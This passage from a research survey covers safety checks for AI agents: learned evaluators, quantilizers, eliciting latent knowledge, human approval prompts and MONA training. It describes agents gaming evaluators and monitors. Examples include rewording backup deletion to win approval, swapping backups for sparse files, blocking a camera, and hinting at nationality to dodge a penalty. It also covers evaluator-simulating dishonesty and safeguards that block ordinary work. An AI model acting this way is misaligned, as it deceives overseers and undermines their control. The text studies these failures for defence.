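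The largest effort to develop the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, and its aims have since changed. In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme had cancelled plans to train specialised AI systems for this work because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills.

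Ammann has since taken over. The programme originally planned to demonstrate the method in safety-critical industries and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million intended for training AI systems to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

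Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's code already describes most of what the program will do, so a model of the program can match its real behavior relatively closely. Ammann cites an earlier American project whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a helicopter. Even in cybersecurity, she expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind them.

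## Judging plans with a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator is a model that scores or approves plans without a formal proof. It needs only the plan and instructions in ordinary language, whereas a proof needs a precise requirement and an accurate action model, and most plans come with neither. Given the step "remove old files in /var/archive2, 250 GB", a language model might flag that these could be the only backups, even though nobody wrote a rule about that directory. It can also apply a word like "destructive" without a formal definition.

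An evaluator can approve a harmful plan or refuse a good one. We need both error rates to judge an evaluator, because it could avoid approving any harmful plans by refusing every plan.

### Classifying and criticising

The simplest evaluators are classifiers. They read a proposed action, the current situation and the rules, and label the action safe or unsafe before it runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared four evaluators on recorded runs of web agents, some of which had encountered instructions planted by attackers. It reports each evaluator's overall accuracy and the share of safe steps it wrongly flagged. If that share is below the evaluator's overall error rate, the share of unsafe steps it missed must be above the overall error rate, which is a weighted average of the two.

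| Evaluator | All steps mislabelled | Safe steps flagged | Unsafe steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 21.1% | 6.2% | more than 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 10.6% | 2.5% | more than 10.6% |
| HarmonyGuard | 10.5% | 5.2% | more than 10.5% |
| SafePred | 9.4% | 4.5% | more than 9.4% |

The true miss rates could be much higher. If one step in five was unsafe, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 43% of the unsafe steps and SafePred missed 29%. False alarms also add up over a long plan. If an evaluator wrongly flags 4.5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 60% of harmless twenty-step plans.

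A flag is less disruptive if the agent can respond to it. HarmonyGuard compares the agent's output with written policies and, when it finds a problem, returns criticism the agent can use to revise the output. In the same study, with the older model GPT-4o as the agent, this raised conformance on web tasks with planted instructions from 55% to 93%, and the safe success rate from 51% to 68%.

It did much worse on computer tasks where the harm appears only later, such as storing passwords in plain text. Conformance stayed at 93%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 23% to 7%. The criticism apparently hindered the agent without identifying the actual risks.

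### Predicting consequences

SafePred tries to catch delayed harm by asking a second language model what an action will lead to. This second model serves as a world model, a learned substitute for the handwritten action model of classical planning. For each proposed action, the system works as follows:

1. The world model receives the task, the current screen, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the safety policies.
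2. It describes the immediate effect of the action and its likely effect on the rest of the task.
3. It lists the policies that these effects would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that upgrades the system-wide Python version to run one project. The upgrade fixes the immediate problem but breaks other services that depend on the old version. On the server, a similar prediction might show that moving the archive will stop the nightly billing job.

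With SafePred, the GPT-4o agent's conformance rose from 55% to 98% on the web tasks and from 87% to 99% on the computer tasks. The evidence on delayed harm is more limited than it looks. The published 35% success rate for tasks with delayed risks appears to be the rate for all the computer tasks together. Judging from the other percentages, there were 44 tasks with delayed risks, and the agent completed 11 of them with SafePred and 10 without any safeguard. Violations on these tasks fell from three to none.

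A later test with newer models found less consistent benefits. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each of four models act as both agent and world model, and blocked actions that the world model predicted would be unsafe. The table compares results without and with this check. The scores for digital tasks run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, digital tasks | Completion, digital tasks | Safe success rate, household tasks |
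|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four models safer on digital tasks, but on household tasks it clearly helped only Gemini. It also made the models process about six times as much text on digital tasks and three times as much on household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) reduces this computation by replacing the language model with a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of risk.

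Part of the problem is that the predictions get worse further ahead. Zhao and colleagues found that several models missed many more risky actions when predicting more than one action ahead. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable only because most actions are harmless.

Better predictions may not be enough, however. When the researchers first ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in a sandbox and used the real result instead of a prediction, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions. When they replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, safety rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. This suggests some of the apparent gain in safety comes from agents getting less done.

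### When the agent searches for a high rating

So far, we have treated the evaluator's mistakes as accidents that occur at some fixed rate. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorem, made a more general version of this argument in 2022. It has three premises:

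1. Aim: the agent looks for the plan that the evaluator will rate highest.
2. Error: the evaluator rates some harmful plans above every good one.
3. Reach: the agent's search is broad enough to find one of those plans.

If all three hold, the agent ends up with a harmful plan that the evaluator approves. Suppose an evaluator rates the three-step plan for the server 8 out of 10 and "delete the only backups" 1 out of 10. The agent can word the deletion in many ways, and one of them, "remove superseded archive copies", gets a 9. The agent can arrive at this wording without intending to deceive, simply by keeping the version with the highest rating. A more capable agent can search more widely, so an evaluator that was good enough for one agent may fail with its successor.

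The argument is about what the agent aims for when it plans. Developers can train an agent on ratings without making it aim for high ratings, because training may give it other goals.

An evaluator is much more likely to approve a harmful plan when the agent searches for one that passes. Suppose the evaluator approves 1% of harmful plans. If an agent proposes a harmful plan only by accident, in one task out of 200, the evaluator approves one in only one task out of 20,000. But if an agent keeps submitting harmful plans, and each has an independent 1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

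In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the evaluator always approves 1% of the kinds of harmful plan and always rejects the rest. An agent that submits a hundred versions of one kind has a 1% chance of getting any approved, while an agent that tries a hundred different kinds is back at 63%. Once one agent has found a kind that passes, any other agent that learns of it can succeed on its first attempt.

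The evaluator's errors may also match the agent's, especially if both run on the same model. If the agent assumes from the name /var/archive2 that it holds old copies, the evaluator may well assume the same, and the deletion will pass without any search.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. If the system stops after three refusals, the chance in the independent case falls to 3%. But the system can count only the plans that the agent submits. An agent that can predict the evaluator's ratings can try out plans in its reasoning and submit only the one it expects to rate highest. Criticism makes this easier, because explaining why one plan failed also helps the agent find another that will pass.

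Blocking harmful actions doesn't necessarily lead an agent to a safe plan, either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer transactions in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Quantilizers

One reply is to limit how hard the agent searches. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the method, which starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a human administrator might choose. The quantilizer ranks these plans by rating and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of ordinary plans instead of always choosing the best.

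Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary planner chooses plan a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) the harm the plan causes, which is never negative. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q, and it gives every other plan a probability of 0. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

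Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives the bound on expected harm:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

This bound doesn't depend on the evaluator's ratings, so it holds however wrong they are. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary plans deletes the only backups, and the evaluator mistakenly rates those plans highest. An agent that always picks the top plan deletes the backups every time. A quantilizer deletes them in one task out of 1,000 with q = 0.1, and in one out of 100 with q = 0.01. With q = 0.0001, it also deletes them every time, so the bound offers no protection.

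A similar bound applies to a simple procedure that agents could use today, which is to draw N plans from the ordinary distribution and choose the one with the highest rating. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other method can offer a better guarantee. If a method makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as usual, that plan might contain all the hidden harm.

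The guarantee depends on ordinary plans being fairly safe. If ordinary plans were drawn with equal probability from the nine combinations of actions that free enough space on the server, eight out of nine would delete the backups. Human plans are a better starting point, but what is ordinary can change. MIRI argued that a quantilizer could avoid handing its task to a dangerous optimiser if doing so was very unlikely under its distribution. Administrators now routinely hand tasks to AI agents, so it might not be unlikely under a distribution based on their recent work.

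The bound also assumes that the ratings leave out only harms. Suppose careful administrators test that they can restore a backup before they change anything, and the evaluator gives no credit for this because it takes time. The quantilizer will tend to discard their plans, and the bound doesn't include this loss. Carey shows that if the hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

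Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where small increases in risk can multiply. Suppose that a harmful procedure takes five steps, and that an ordinary administrator takes each with probability 1/10, given the steps before it. The administrator completes the whole procedure once in 100,000 tasks on average. If the evaluator rates the harmful option highest at every step, a quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 at each step always completes the procedure. The limit on expected harm is 1/q times the ordinary level after one step and 1/qⁿ times that level after n steps.

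We can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, which brings the limit back to 1/q. But the quantilizer then rarely picks excellent long plans. If only one ordinary plan in 100,000 has a top-tenth choice at all five steps, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will pick such a plan in at most one task in 10,000.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop but was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximised the reward fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

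### Agents that do not aim for the rating

Another reply rejects the premise about the agent's aim. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, a follow-up to his argument, Turner proposes that an agent's values should guide its search instead of being the thing it tries to satisfy. A person who cares about doing a job well usually considers a few plans and picks a good one, rather than searching every possible plan for the one that would most impress them. They also have a reason to avoid plans that would fool their judgment, because being fooled would lead to worse work.

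On the server, an agent that cares about the data has a reason to check what is in /var/archive2, but an agent that only wants a high safety rating has a reason to skip the check when the result might lower the rating.

Nobody knows how to reliably give an agent the right values, and an agent whose values are slightly wrong can choose a harmful plan without fooling anyone. Considering only a few plans is not enough by itself, because the result depends on how the agent came up with them. An agent can also fool itself under pressure, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise.

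If the proposal worked, an evaluator would still be useful as a second check. It would mainly have to catch honest mistakes, so its failure rate should be closer to the one in 20,000 from the earlier example than to 63%.

### Training on plans that fool the evaluator

Developers can also try to correct the evaluator's mistakes by having an agent search for harmful plans that the evaluator approves. They then label those plans as harmful and train the evaluator on them. If this reduced the approval rate for harmful plans from 1% to 0.01%, an agent making 100 independent attempts would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one approved. With 10,000 attempts, the chance would again be 63%.

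Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, because the evaluator has to handle every plan the agent can find, while the agent needs only one plan that the evaluator misjudges. But the same training that improves an agent's planning could also improve an evaluator's judgment, so the evaluator doesn't have to fall behind. Developers also decide how many attempts the agent gets and what information the evaluator sees. Absolute security may therefore be the wrong standard for an office agent with limited attempts.

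A more basic limit of this kind of training is that someone has to recognise that a plan is harmful before they can label it, and the plans most likely to fool the evaluator may fool people too.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond but make the camera show a picture of it, so the predicted video would look perfect.

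The same thing could happen on the server. An agent can free 250 GB by replacing the backups with sparse files, which are listed at full size but take up almost no disk space. A monitoring page that shows file names and sizes will look the same as before. An administrator who suspects this can try to restore a backup on another machine, but there may be no such test when a plan's effects are too complicated for people to follow.

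To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera will show a false picture. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such facts truthfully. A natural approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train it on cases where they know the answer and hope its answers stay truthful in cases where they don't.

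Two very different reporters would give the same answers in training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's calculations imply, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the video. In easy cases, the person is right, so both reporters answer correctly. When the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

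In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year, and they then offered prizes for solutions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a case where each training strategy it had thought of would fail. The entries met similar difficulties. Some proposed to detect a human simulator by its usefulness for predicting people's answers on other tasks. ARC replied in *ELK prize results* that training might produce a scrambled human simulator that does badly on those tasks.

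Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the worry about human simulators in two theorems. They consider agents that perform optimally on the training objective, and call an answer honest if it is what the agent itself considers most probable.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
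- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The second theorem applies to any method that doesn't favor some agents over others when they do equally well in training. It shows that such methods can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal calculations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for further work.

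There is some evidence that this could work. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could often recover the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. But the researchers could tell whether a probe was working because they already knew the correct answers. They could not check a probe this way on a plan that nobody understands.

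Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling the model how reliable its evaluator is. They trained a small model to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit additions were correct, but also rewarded it to varying degrees for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they described an evaluator that could not be swayed at all, which was stricter than any the model had seen. The model then accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 22% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to respond to the description in only six of them. Anyone can check one-digit additions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would report something that its evaluators could not find out for themselves.

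## Asking a person to approve the plan

The administrator may know something that no evaluator could find in the plan, such as that /var/archive2 holds the only database backups. Asking for approval lets the administrator use that knowledge before the agent acts. Whether this saves the backups depends on which decisions the administrator gets to review and what information each request includes.

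### Plans, single actions and irreversible actions

If the administrator approves the whole plan once, they see all its steps together. This is the best chance to notice that two steps, each harmless alone, would delete both copies of a backup. But the approval doesn't cover any replacement plan.

Approving every action separately covers new plans, but it produces many more prompts, each showing a single step. An administrator who approves deleting one copy in the morning and the other in the afternoon may never realize that the two approvals together delete both copies.

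The agent can instead ask for approval only before irreversible actions, a rule much like the one Canonaco and colleagues suggested. The person then sees very few prompts, but the agent or the software around it has to judge correctly which actions are reversible.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to run a single action. Part of this gap probably reflects users' preferences, since a user may reject a safe plan because it builds the wrong feature.

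A rejection can also be ambiguous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete /var/archive2 with one command might try to empty it with another.

### Showing effects instead of descriptions

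A description like "remove old files in /var/archive2, 250 GB" repeats any mistake the agent has made about the files. The exact command is more reliable, but it doesn't show what the directory contains.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example that even an expert couldn't judge from the command alone. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of their two example projects it deletes the source code and its history. Their system, Caper, therefore runs each command before deciding on it:

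1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated container where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with network access switched off. It records file changes, reads of passwords and other secrets, and attempted connections.
3. It condenses this record into a short report. In one case, 165 KB of raw records became 3.4 KB.
4. An approver compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

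The tests of Caper used a language model as the approver, so the results show the value of the information but don't measure human attention. In tasks that hid the damage inside a tool the agent had to run, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and at least 35% with each of six existing systems. Each dangerous task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions, while approvers that relied on text tended to block both versions.

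A snapshot would show that 250 GB of database files disappear, but not that they are the only backups. It would also make moving the archive look harmless, because the billing job that reads it doesn't run until night. A useful approval prompt would therefore also list any other copies of the files and the jobs that have recently read them, using the server's own records.

The agent's explanations can make a reviewer's judgment worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the approver did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. A human reviewer may need some explanation to understand an unfamiliar command, but the explanation should come after the facts about the command's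 effects.

### Approval-directed agents

An agent that asks for approval has usually chosen its plan for some other reason. In 2014, Christiano proposed making approval the basis of the choice itself. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives his account, which imagines an overseer called Hugh. The agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

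E[V(a)],

where V(a) is Hugh's rating on reflection. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which maximises a utility function U.

On the server, an approval-directed agent that knew what the files were would leave the backups alone, because it would predict a terrible rating for deleting them. Nobody would have to name the backups in advance. Hugh could oversee many agents at once, since they would predict his ratings and he wouldn't have to rate most actions himself. An agent could also predict how he would rate an action if he had far more time and help than he really has.

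The drawback is that an action has to look good to both the agent and Hugh, the person rating its actions, so whichever has worse judgment limits the quality of the decisions. A chess program built this way would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano replies that Hugh could rate much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. Many well-judged small steps could add up to better chess than Hugh's own.

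Christiano also expects mistakes in the design to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly and someone soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. This assumes that the agent doesn't search for actions that Hugh would overrate, which an agent with a learned evaluator might do. Christiano proposes applying approval to the agent's internal steps too. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for flattering descriptions, so the agent wouldn't start one. He thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without goals appearing somewhere inside it.

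How Hugh assigns ratings also matters. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a copy of the backups is good, and believes the administrator knows whether it is. If the administrator always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, deleting the originals has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent deletes them. If the administrator instead gives a wrongful deletion −1,000, the expected rating of deleting falls to about −9, so the agent waits.

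Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, as with a bridge that might collapse, Hugh should sometimes make the agent consult him in person even if it already knows his answer. The agent will then also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

### MONA: training on one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method changes reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward.

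Suppose the server agent first changes what the monitoring tool counts, then earns a reward because the tool shows 200 GB free. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …,

so the later reward strengthens the earlier tampering, even if nobody notices it. MONA removes the later terms and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

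rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The administrator sees no good reason to reconfigure the monitoring tool, so that step receives no reward. The agent can still learn long plans, provided each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments.

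| Task | How the agent could cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | Cheated | Wrote better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the wording | Cheated | Ignored nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Cheated | Pushed in one box |

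In the loan task's artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This let it avoid the penalty and still score higher than it could have without using nationality. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

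The experiments show that the mechanism works, but on a very small scale. The two language-model tasks each had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. In the loan task, the overseer's approval seems to have mattered little, because the results were much the same when a mistake in the code rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. Most of the benefit there probably came from preventing later rewards from affecting the first step.

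An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward. This makes it perform worse when the reward is right, though it helps when the reward is wrong. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. In the box task, training the agent to look several steps ahead made up for the overseer's poor estimates, but looking further ahead also made cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

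The method also can't prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that just lists the answers the tests expect. Deleting the backups is a single step too, so MONA would discourage it only if the overseer recognised what the files were.

The overseer must also predict a step's effects rather than wait to observe them. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as the approval for the first step. The agent went back to hinting at nationality. Caper does base approval on observed effects, but its decisions don't train the agent. If a company later used such decisions as training rewards, it could bring back the cheating that MONA is meant to prevent.

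### How carefully people review

All of this assumes that the overseer pays attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

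Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents didn't explain the difference. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, looked more closely at risky actions, including destructive commands. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or careful people may both inspect diffs and look closely at risky actions.

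These answers are self-reported, and quick approval isn't always careless, because most requests are harmless. High acceptance rates don't necessarily show inattention either, and they matter less than whether people stop the few dangerous requests. Anthropic's acceptance rates for Claude Code were 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

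Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

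The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts by default. People can do better when the prompts are few and plainly worded. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the actions that went too far.

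Automated approval also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that its approver missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

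An automated approver may do much worse on vague instructions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the approver missed 81% of the risky actions. Many were file edits, which it never examined. An automated approver can therefore be a poor judge of what an administrator meant by "old files", even if it is much better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command.

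### Do agents know when to ask?

If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it has to recognise the doubtful cases. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this ability with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and similar tasks. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

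The scenarios include 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves an image to the trash or deletes it permanently.

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. The table compares each model with their majority view.

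| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
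| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Judged against the students' answers, most models failed to ask when they should have more often than they asked unnecessarily. Those answers are a rough standard, however, because the students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios. Comparisons between the paired scenarios depend less on the students' views. The models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. They acted 17 to 63 points less often, depending on the model, when the action was irreversible, though some of these pairs also differed in other ways.

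Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Every model asked less often during these tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has the lowest rate of acting wrongly in the table, went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. In the tasks, for instance, the model had to come up with the action itself, and nothing mentioned permission.

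Written rules helped a great deal. When a policy stated exactly when to ask, the three models tested made the right decision in 97–100% of cases. An administrator should therefore write a rule such as "ask before deleting any backup" rather than let the agent decide when to ask. But the models in these tests were under no pressure to finish the task, and agents under such pressure often break rules they have read.

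### Can approval keep up with longer plans?

The first argument against relying on approval is that reviewing takes too much time. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 agent actions, of which 720 reach outside the sandbox and would need approval. At thirty seconds each, reviewing them would take six hours. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. Reviewers also lose attention before they run out of time, as Anthropic's testers showed.

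A reviewer's lack of expertise is a harder problem, because more time doesn't solve it. An administrator who doesn't understand how a database stores its files can't judge a forty-step plan to repair the database. They can approve the plan on trust, which adds no protection, or reject it and lose the benefit of an agent that knows more than they do.

Asking only about irreversible actions reduces the number of prompts and is consistent with a survey in which 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But an agent can misjudge what is reversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently mistook the storage for part of a test version, so it might not have asked even under this rule. Labeling the tool itself as irreversible is safer, because every call that deletes storage then needs approval, however the agent classifies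 it. Some irreversible actions, such as sending email, are also routine, and asking about all of them would bring back the long series of prompts.

Another reply is to let models assist the reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) recommends automated code review because agents already produce more code than people can check thoroughly. A model could also narrow the expertise gap by identifying the fact on which approval depends. An administrator who can't evaluate forty steps can still check the claim "no other copy of these files exists". But the administrator sees only the problems that the model finds. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn about overseers who rely on a stronger predictor, which might correctly predict that a step will earn a high reward without revealing that the reward comes from cheating.

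The principal can also narrow the agent's authority beforehand. In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions needed no review because they stayed inside the sandbox. If too many routine actions still need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox's boundary with narrow permissions, such as one particular test command, rather than broad ones, such as every command that starts with "python". This measure depends least on anyone's attention. For example, a tired administrator can't mistakenly approve the deletion of backups if the agent's account can't delete them.

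People often don't set firm limits. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Yan also had one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. As a result, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who had set no rules and reviewed each action separately. The rule "never delete a backup" would have settled the question in advance, but the administrator would then have to delete outdated backups by hand.

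## Keeping execution within the approved plan

Even after a checker has proved that the three-step plan for the server keeps the backups and the administrator has approved the plan, execution can diverge from it. This can happen because the world differs from the action model, the agent writes a new plan, or the written plan never described what the agent was going to do.

### When the world differs from the action model

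If the cache holds 45 GB instead of the predicted 60, an executor that simply runs all three steps ends 5 GB short of the 200 GB goal. It could detect the shortfall earlier by working backwards from the goal. Moving the archive frees 100 GB, so the agent needs to have freed at least 100 GB before that step. Compressing the logs frees 50 GB, so it needs to have freed at least 50 GB before that one. Clearing the cache frees only 45 GB, so the executor can stop after the first step.

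The same calculation shows which wrong predictions don't matter, so the executor doesn't have to stop at every one and leave most tasks unfinished. If the cache held 55 GB, the prediction would still be wrong, but the plan would free 205 GB and the executor could continue.

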